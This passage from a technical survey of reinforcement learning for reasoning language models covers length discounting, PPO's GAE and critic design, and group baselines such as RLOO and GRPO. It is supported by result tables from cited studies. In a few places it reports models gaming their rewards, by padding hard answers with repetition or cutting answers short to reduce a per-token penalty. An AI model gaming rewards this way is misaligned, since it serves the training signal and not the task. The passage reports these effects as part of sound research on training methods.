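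The theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it, and training optimises a policy that samples its tokens rather than choosing them greedily. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that accuracy and brevity don't conflict until answers get down to some minimum length, which depends on the problem and the model. But length only breaks ties between policies with equal success rates. If another 5,000 tokens of reasoning raise the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the Blackwell-optimal policy generates them. The theorem shows that a suitable discount removes tokens that contribute nothing to success, but not how many such tokens there are.

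The restriction to a class of policies also matters. If a policy could compute anything in one step, the shortest successful response to a maths problem would be the answer alone.

### Discounting the score in practice

For their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO with the reward

$$\gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning. This is score discounting, with two exceptions. The final answer doesn't count toward the length, and the reward for correct formatting stays undiscounted. When the team discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes omitted the tags that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

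The researchers added a KL penalty toward a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with the current policy. They warn that without some such restraint, a model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Because discounted runs produce shorter answers, the team also adjusted the number of completions per prompt where necessary, so that discounted and undiscounted runs trained on similar numbers of tokens.

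To choose $\gamma$, they tried several values and discarded those with lower training accuracy than the undiscounted run. From the rest, they took the one with the shortest answers. The results on test problems were as follows, with lengths in tokens:

| Model | Test set | Accuracy, $\gamma = 1$ | Accuracy, $\gamma < 1$ | Length, $\gamma = 1$ | Length, $\gamma < 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
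| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134.3 | 716.3 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 553.7 | 318.1 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737.5 | 582.3 |
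| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891.4 | 699.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522.1 | 437.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 797.6 | 684.0 |

Answers got shorter in every row, by between 13% and 43%. Accuracy hardly moved on GSM8K and MATH, where the figures average three training runs with ten evaluations each. The ten-point gains on AMC 2023 are less impressive than they look, because that contest set has only 40 problems. Both larger models lost a little accuracy on the Olympiad problems. The results support little more than the claim that answers got shorter while accuracy stayed about the same.

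In a separate sweep with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, lower values of $\gamma$ consistently shortened answers but could also reduce accuracy. The theory predicts this once a short, less reliable policy has the higher discounted return.

These results all come from short completions. The team capped completions at 786 tokens for GSM8K, 2,048 for MATH and 4,096 for the training set behind the larger models' results, and raised the GSM8K cap to 1,536 for the sweep. No average length in the table exceeds 1,264 tokens. Much of the text in answers this short may be dispensable, but we can't infer from that how much of a 30,000-token solution is.

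If every answer in a group is right, undiscounted GRPO learns nothing from the group, because all the rewards are equal. A discount gives shorter answers slightly higher rewards, and GRPO's standard formula divides these small differences by the rewards' standard deviation. Four right answers with 200, 210, 220 and 230 reasoning tokens then get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and nearly the same at $\gamma = 0.99$. In such groups, moving $\gamma$ closer to one barely weakens the pressure towards shorter answers, although the Blackwell argument relies on that pressure fading.

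*Learning When to Think* (2026) contrasts the reward used by Ayoub and colleagues with GRPO-λ. GRPO-λ applies its decay after normalisation and gives later tokens larger updates, which is closer to position discounting.

### Discounting by position over long answers

Yeo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that they had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. They used PPO with a critic $V$ and let the model generate up to 14,336 tokens. Their advantage estimate allows each type of reward $m$ to have its own discount factor:

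$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,\,t+l} - V(s_t).$$

This is position discounting, since a reward at the end reaches token $t$ multiplied by $\gamma_m^{T-t}$.

One type of reward scored correctness and length once, at the end. As length increased, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0, while an answer that reached the length limit earned −10. The other type was a penalty of 0.05 on each token in a repeated run of 40 tokens, applied where the repetition occurred.

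With the discount factor for repetition fixed at 0.99, lowering the one for correctness gave these test scores, in per cent:

| Discount factor for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests than it had before reinforcement learning. Even at 0.999, it improved on only one.

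Yeo and colleagues also counted how often the model wrote "alternatively", as a rough measure of how often it switched approach. The count rose as the discount factor fell. In one sample from the 0.99 run, the model works on a problem about a quadratic function applied twice, suggesting one idea after another and dropping each within a sentence or two.

They attribute this to training that undervalued the early steps of a solution. At 0.99, a token 500 places before the end gets less than 1% of the final reward, so the model gets almost no reward for starting a slow but sound approach. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. Early tokens also receive little of the −10 penalty for reaching the length limit, and the team reports that this penalty also works better with a high discount factor.

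Lowering the discount factor for repetition from 1 to 0.999, while leaving correctness undiscounted, raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7% to 58.0%. It also improved TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro scores, though AIME fell from 5.0% to 4.6%. The cause of a repeated phrase is usually nearby, whereas the step that decides whether an answer is right can be thousands of tokens earlier.

These results don't contradict those of Ayoub and colleagues, because score discounting would not have singled out the early tokens, and they screened out any $\gamma$ that lowered training accuracy. Yeo and colleagues show that position discounting with an effective horizon of 100 or 1,000 tokens can do real damage when solutions may run to 14,000 tokens.

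### Discounting or a length penalty

Trainers have a practical reason to control answer length. When Yeo and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a right answer and no discount, answers from both models they trained grew until they hit the context window limit, and accuracy fell. Their length-dependent reward made training more stable. But it also penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, and with enough training the model began to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition.

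A simpler option is to subtract a fixed penalty $c$ for every token, which changes the objective to $p - c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small per-token penalty as equivalent to discounting. The two agree when success is certain. They differ when failure is possible, because the penalty also applies to wrong answers, while discounting leaves a reward of 0 unchanged.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using 600 tokens per attempt. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, an attempt has an expected return of $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so the model would do better to stop at once. With score discounting at $\gamma = 0.999$, the expected return is about 0.27, which is better than the 0 it would get by stopping.

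*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that with a per-token penalty, a model can learn to end its answers early to reduce the penalty instead of solving the problem. The paper adds that the penalty has to be large enough to affect behaviour but small enough not to overwhelm the reward for success, and that no single value is likely to suit problems that need very different amounts of work.

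Fatemi and colleagues consider discounting the milder option but still advise against it, because the model may never learn the value of the right answer if the necessary reasoning is longer than the effective horizon. The runs by Yeo and colleagues are consistent with this warning. Fatemi and colleagues recommend lowering $\lambda$ instead, which controls how much weight generalised advantage estimation gives to distant changes in the critic's prediction.

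How much accuracy a model loses by giving shorter answers also depends on how long its answers were to begin with. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of length control with a cap of 16,000 tokens. For many combinations of model and test, accuracy rises with length up to a peak, then levels off or declines. A discount that shortens answers longer than this peak could save tokens without reducing accuracy, but the same discount would reduce accuracy in a model whose answers are already shorter than the peak.

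So far, few studies have directly tested score discounting on very long answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, describes discounting as a largely unexplored way to control length. *Learning When to Think* builds on the reward used by Ayoub and colleagues but gives each of the model's reasoning modes its own discount factor and base reward, so that one setting doesn't have to suit every kind of problem. For agents that act over many turns, *ProCredit* (2026) reports that discounting reduced the number of turns, with accuracy losses mostly on medium and hard tasks.

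## How PPO's value function passes the final reward back to tokens

PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to turn changes in its critic's predictions into an advantage for each token, and the parameter $\lambda$ sets how much distant changes count. At the usual setting of 0.95, almost none of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places before the end, even when $\gamma = 1$. In 2025, several teams training models on long maths solutions found that this setting hurt PPO's performance and replaced it in different ways.

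### The critic

The critic has a scalar head, a last layer that outputs a single number, whereas the policy's last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a transformer language model, the output at each position depends only on the text up to that position. One pass over a finished completion therefore gives a prediction $V(s_t)$ for every prefix.

If a verifier awards 1 or 0 and there is no discount, the correct prediction is the probability that the policy will reach a right answer from that prefix. A trainer can't observe this probability, only whether one particular continuation succeeded. The simplest way to train the critic is to use that score as the target at every prefix of the completion and minimise the squared error

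$$\big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2 .$$

Predicting the average target minimises the expected squared error. If 30% of completions with similar openings are correct, the critic should learn to predict about 0.3 for those openings, even though each target is 0 or 1.

The trainer computes the advantages before it updates the critic. Schulman and colleagues explain why in their GAE paper, using an extreme case. If the critic first fitted the batch so closely that its predictions had no errors, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

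### From predictions to advantages

GAE starts from the temporal-difference residual, which compares the critic's predictions before and after a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a single final reward, this is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for every token but the last. The last residual is $R - V(s_T)$, the actual score minus the critic's final prediction. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of the residuals from token $t$ onward:

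$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} .$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the token's own residual remains. If the critic is exact, that residual is the token's true advantage, which is how much the token changes the probability of success.

When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both one, the sum telescopes:

$$\hat A_t = \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \big(V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(R - V(s_T)\big) = R - V(s_t).$$

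Each prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final reward and the prediction at token $t$ remain, and the critic serves only as a baseline.

For an example, take a right answer of five tokens ($R = 1$) with invented critic values:

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or score after it | Residual | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ |
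|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.351 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 (score) | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. Token 5 has only its own residual, 0.1. Token 4 has $0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.295$, token 3 has $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.295 = 0.580$, and so on up to the first token.

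The second token lowers the predicted chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, yet its advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is +0.4 because this answer was correct. If the critic's values are exact, 60% of the continuations after this token fail, each giving the token an advantage of $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. The average advantage is $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = -0.2$, which equals the residual. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it can have the wrong sign for a single answer.

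Even within one answer, the second token gets a smaller advantage than the third. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage minus the next token's equals the change in the critic's prediction, here $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. These differences are only as accurate as the critic's predictions, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TPPO* that a standard PPO critic got the direction of change between points in an answer right only about half the time.

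### The clipped update

Once every token has an advantage, PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of completions. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

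where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 before the update and its advantage is positive. The update raises the probability, but above 0.12 the expression is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability, and the token's gradient is zero below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when updates from other tokens have moved the probability the wrong way. If the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still raises the probability.

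On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, the objective clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the unclipped objective averaged −0.39. At the first step on each batch, $\rho_t = 1$, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by $\hat A_t$. GAE, not clipping, determines how much credit each token gets from the final reward.

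### How far the final reward reaches

Collecting the terms of the GAE sum at $\gamma = 1$ gives a more revealing form:

$$\hat A_t = \Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t} R\Big] - V(s_t).$$

The bracket is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, for a token 100 places before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. At 1,000 places, its weight is below $10^{-22}$. The rest of the weight is on the critic's predictions, with 64% of the total on the next 20 predictions.

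GAE's weighting resembles position discounting, since in both cases the weight on $R$ falls exponentially with a token's distance from the reward. But GAE replaces the lost share of the reward with the critic's predictions, which at $\gamma = 1$ estimate the full, undiscounted final reward, while discounting replaces it with nothing. If the critic is exact, the average of $\hat A_t$ over continuations is therefore the same for every $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues show more generally that $\gamma < 1$ biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient however good the critic is, whereas $\lambda < 1$ biases it only when the critic is wrong.

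A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise in the advantage estimates. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with 2,500-token answers, the critic is exact, and each token typically changes the chance of success by one percentage point, up or down. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on how the other 2,499 tokens turn out, while its own contribution is only 0.01 in size. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only the changes over the next few dozen tokens count for much, and the advantage's standard deviation drops from 0.5 to about 0.03. Estimating the token's effect with the same precision would then take roughly 240 times fewer samples.

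A lower $\lambda$ makes the advantages more sensitive to the critic's errors. In the five-token example, if the critic predicts 0.8 after the second token instead of the correct 0.4, the second token's advantage changes from −0.2 to +0.2 at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it rises by only 0.02, to 0.371. At $\lambda = 1$ it stays at 0.4, because the wrong prediction cancels out.

A single error therefore has little effect at 0.95, but neighbouring predictions tend to have similar errors. If the critic fails to detect a mistake in a solution and overrates each of the next 100 prefixes by 0.4, more than 99% of that error ends up in the advantage of the token where the mistake occurred. The final reward for the failed answer has a weight of less than 1%, which is too small to correct the error. The advantages of early tokens in a long answer thus depend almost entirely on the critic's accuracy.

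The stated objective is still the average final reward. A lower $\lambda$ changes only the estimate of the direction that improves it. If that estimate is biased, more data won't remove the bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that training can then settle on a poor policy that isn't even a local optimum, meaning that some small change would still improve it.

The usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 comes from older uses of reinforcement learning, such as simulated robots and Atari games. In the GAE paper's experiments, a two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. It got a reward at every timestep, mostly for its forward speed, so much of an action's effect showed up in the rewards within a few dozen timesteps. A maths solution may run to thousands of tokens, with no reward until the last one.

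### Why PPO failed on long solutions

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines how PPO fails when a model writes a long chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer. The team, at ByteDance, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a few dozen examples of the desired format, then ran PPO mostly on maths problems, many from past rounds of AIME, an American competition. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its test scores fell.

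There was no obvious reason for the verifier to favour short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for tokens near the start of an answer. They attribute this to how the critic was initialised. Like InstructGPT's critic, theirs began as a copy of a reward model, which learns to score finished answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete text. Used as a critic, it predicts more and more reward as the answer goes on, whether or not the reasoning is good.

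These meaningless increases add up in the GAE sum. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token for this reason alone, the advantage of a token far from the end is too high by about 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$. For a token with only ten such increases to come, including its own, the error is about 0.008. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this extra advantage for early tokens makes the model write shorter answers. Their explanation is weakest on why it would make the model stop early, but the collapse did disappear once they corrected the critic's starting point.

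Their second diagnosis concerns how the critic learns during training. Many implementations set the critic's target by adding the GAE advantage to the old prediction, which gives the bracketed average in the formula above, instead of using $R$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early prefix consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions for slightly later prefixes. If the critic were a lookup table trained repeatedly on the same 8,000-token answer, information about the score would move back roughly 20 tokens per round and take about 400 rounds to reach the beginning. A neural network generalises between prefixes and can be faster, but its errors spread in the same way.

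Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem and call the combination value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Before reinforcement learning starts, value pretraining trains the critic on the actual scores of answers generated by a fixed policy. The critic's error fell fast at first and then slowly. The team thinks the critic was first adjusting to the scale of the rewards and then learning which text leads to success. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

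The other remedy gives the two networks separate values of $\lambda$. The critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the final reward. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and VC-PPO scored 41.9% with completions limited to about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9% in the same setup.

The team also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while holding the critic's at one. Besides AIME, it tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces. The scores were, in per cent:

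| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Setting the policy's $\lambda$ to one gave the worst results on all three. For the policy, a little bias from a well-prepared critic was therefore better than the full noise of the final reward.

It's less clear how much the decay of the reward in the critic's targets hurt performance. VC-PPO without separate lambdas scored 29.4% on AIME and 46.9% on GPQA, the same as the table's last row, which suggests that the run used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it measures the harm from a noisy policy update, and no run in the paper isolates the effect of the decay.

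The policy can use any critic without additional bias only at $\lambda = 1$, although Yuan and colleagues argue that this holds for any $\lambda$. Their derivation correctly drops $V(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. But when $\lambda < 1$, the predictions for later prefixes stay in the sum, and those prefixes contain the token. A critic that wrongly raises its prediction whenever the word "therefore" appears would push the policy toward writing "therefore". The critic's accuracy therefore still matters, and separate lambdas help by improving it.

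### A lambda that depends on length

A month later, an overlapping team at ByteDance extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep value pretraining and the critic's $\lambda$ of one but let the policy's $\lambda$ vary with the length $\ell$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05 .$$

The sum of residuals covers $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha\ell$ tokens, by the formula for the effective horizon with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. This is a fixed 5% of the answer's length. For a 10,000-token answer, it is 500 tokens, compared with 20 at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95.

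*VAPO* motivates the change by pointing out that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, which leaves the final reward with practically no weight. Yet its own setting leaves the first token with even less than that. The weight is $\lambda^{\ell-1}$, and for long answers this approaches $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion:

| Answer length | Weight of $R$ for the first token, fixed $\lambda = 0.95$ | Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | Weight of $R$ for the first token |
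|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.8 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 400 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.95 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1,000 | $6 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.98 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 10,000 | about $10^{-223}$ | 0.998 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The adaptive rule gives the final reward less weight than the fixed setting does for answers under 400 tokens, and more weight for longer ones. Even in longer answers, the weight is too small to affect the first token. It is about 37% or more only for tokens in the last 5% of an answer.

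The rule probably helps by giving the critic more text to judge from, since it cannot be helping by carrying the final reward directly to the start of a solution. Twenty tokens after a doubtful step, the solution has barely progressed, but after five hundred the model may have reached a contradiction or confirmed the result, and the critic's prediction can reflect that. Because the critic is trained on the actual scores, its prediction at that point serves as an estimate of the final score. A larger $\alpha$ would pass more of the actual score directly to early tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses the same rule with $\alpha = 0.4$, which passes about 8% to the first token.

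On AIME 2024, again with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but without any fine-tuning first, the full *VAPO* recipe scored 60% and ordinary PPO 5%. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 60% |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

The recipe's four other components concern clipping, loss averaging, extra imitation of right answers, and sampling several completions per prompt. Removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The drops for all seven components add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between the full recipe and ordinary PPO. The components evidently depend on one another, so the 15 points for the length-adaptive rule are what it adds to this recipe, not what it would add to plain PPO. Three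 runs of the full recipe all peaked at 60 or 61, so the headline score is unlikely to be the result of a single lucky run.

### Setting both parameters to one

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead simplified PPO in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They set $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ for the policy, so each token's raw advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. They also left out the KL penalty and used a reward of 1 or 0. Their critic started from the same pretrained model as the policy, with a randomly initialised scalar head, which avoided the skew that comes from starting with a reward model.

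Each batch had 128 prompts with 64 completions each, 8,192 in all. The policy took one gradient step per batch and the critic took 12. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this recipe scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on the hardest subset of GPQA. DeepSeek's earlier critic-free run from the same base model had scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%. Hu and colleagues report that they needed a tenth as many training steps.

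When they compared values of $\lambda$, training was stable at 1 and the reward rose quickly to about 0.8. At 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer lengths became erratic. They also report that a $\gamma$ below one shortened answers and held back final performance, which is consistent with experiments by Yeo and colleagues in which position discounting did harm.

The finding on $\lambda$ seems to contradict VC-PPO, where a policy $\lambda$ of one did worst. Differences between the critics may explain this. Yuan and colleagues pretrained their critic, so its predictions were useful from the first step. Hu and colleagues began with a random scalar head, and early in training a $\lambda$ of 0.95 would have passed the critic's errors to the policy. Their 64 completions per prompt also averaged out much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ would otherwise have to remove. Neither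 team tested this explanation by varying the critic's preparation and the policy's $\lambda$ together. The final AIME 2024 scores don't resolve the question either, since they were almost equal (48.8% for VC-PPO and 48.1% for Open-Reasoner-Zero) and the models were trained on different problems.

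## Replacing the value function with a group of sampled answers

At $\lambda = 1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, which doesn't have to come from a neural network. If the model answers the same prompt several times, the average score estimates the prompt's value, which is the model's chance of success before it has written anything. This is much simpler than using a critic, but it gives one baseline for the whole answer instead of a new one at every token.

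### What a critic costs

The critic is typically as large as the language model, and training a network of that size takes far more memory than running it. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a common setup stores about 16 bytes per trained parameter: the weight in two precisions, its gradient, and two running averages of past gradient values. A critic with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text, while a frozen reward model of the same size needs about 14.

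The critic's estimates can also be inaccurate, because the policy keeps changing and the critic has to keep relearning what the policy's unfinished answers are worth. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a badly initialised critic made PPO collapse on long maths solutions. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *LE CRITIQUE* that critic-free methods often perform better when the critic fits poorly, and that the extra engineering has made critics hard to justify.

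The cheapest replacement is a moving average of all recent rewards, but it ignores how hard each prompt is. Suppose the model solves easy prompts 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the moving average is 0.5. Most answers to easy prompts then get a positive weight and most answers to hard ones a negative weight, whatever the merits of each answer. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and a baseline $b$, the average squared weight on the gradient is

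$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2 .$$

This is 0.25 for both kinds of prompt when $b = 0.5$, and 0.09 when $b$ is the prompt's own success rate. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, the noise falls in about the same proportion. Most of the benefit in this example comes from knowing how hard the prompt is, which a few extra answers can reveal.

### ReMax: one greedy answer

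ReMax, a method from 2023, uses a single extra answer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives an update that, for one sampled answer $y$, amounts to

$$\big(R(x, y) - R(x, \bar y)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\bar y$ is the answer that the model gives under greedy decoding. The name combines REINFORCE with argmax, the operation that picks the most probable token at each step. The greedy answer doesn't depend on the tokens sampled for $y$, so subtracting its score leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

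According to the survey, ReMax relies on three features of RLHF: fast simulation, deterministic transitions and a single reward for the whole trajectory. The model can quickly generate another answer from the same prompt.

The greedy answer's score is a crude baseline when a verifier gives only 0 or 1. If the model solves a prompt 60% of the time and its greedy answer is right, the average squared weight is 0.4, compared with 0.6 without a baseline and 0.24 with the true success rate as the baseline. If the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and has no effect. On a prompt with a 25% success rate, a correct greedy answer raises the average squared weight from 0.25 to 0.75. ReMax is better suited to reward models, because their graded scores make it more likely that the greedy answer's score is close to the average.

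### RLOO: the other answers

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets its baseline from answers that the trainer also learns from. The model samples $K$ answers to a prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

The gradient estimate stays unbiased because the policy samples the answers independently. Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF and argued that PPO is designed to control high variance in gradient estimates, which is mostly not a problem when fine-tuning language models.

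PPO uses a critic to reduce noise and limits each update, both of which make sense for a policy that starts at random. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model, however, already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, despite its enormous vocabulary. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that REINFORCE has a long record of failing on text, but attribute this to experiments that started from random or weak models.

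They tested this on models of about 7 billion parameters. The reward that PPO reached fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off slightly improved performance, which suggests that the policy was changing slowly anyway. They then compared methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat reference answers, with these win rates in per cent:

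| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, $K = 2$ | The other answer | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, $K = 4$ | The other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO in the last column probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. The second and third rows are more informative, and there a critic that made a separate prediction for every token did no better than a moving average of past rewards.

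These experiments used a context of only 512 tokens, and the answers were short. Fewer of a strong starting policy's choices are truly random, but a 10,000-token solution still contains many more random choices than a 60-token reply.

### GRPO: the group mean and standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to save the resources that PPO spends on its critic. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

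$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j .$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$, which then enters PPO's clipped objective. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on maths models that use tools, gives the full formula without a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\Bigg].$$

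Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for each token. Dividing by length gives each token of a long answer less weight. Some later variants change this weighting.

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and a verifier accepts two answers. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. For a right answer, the average of the other seven is $1/7$, and for a wrong one it is $2/7$. The advantages are:

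| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy answer wrong | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy answer right | 0 | −1 |
| Group mean, undivided | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

GRPO's figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by eight. Software that divides by seven gives 1.62 and −0.54 instead.

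An answer's own reward is part of the group mean, so the baseline depends on the tokens it is supposed to judge. This breaks the condition for an unbiased gradient, but without the division the damage is only a change of scale. Splitting the mean into the answer's own share and everyone else's gives

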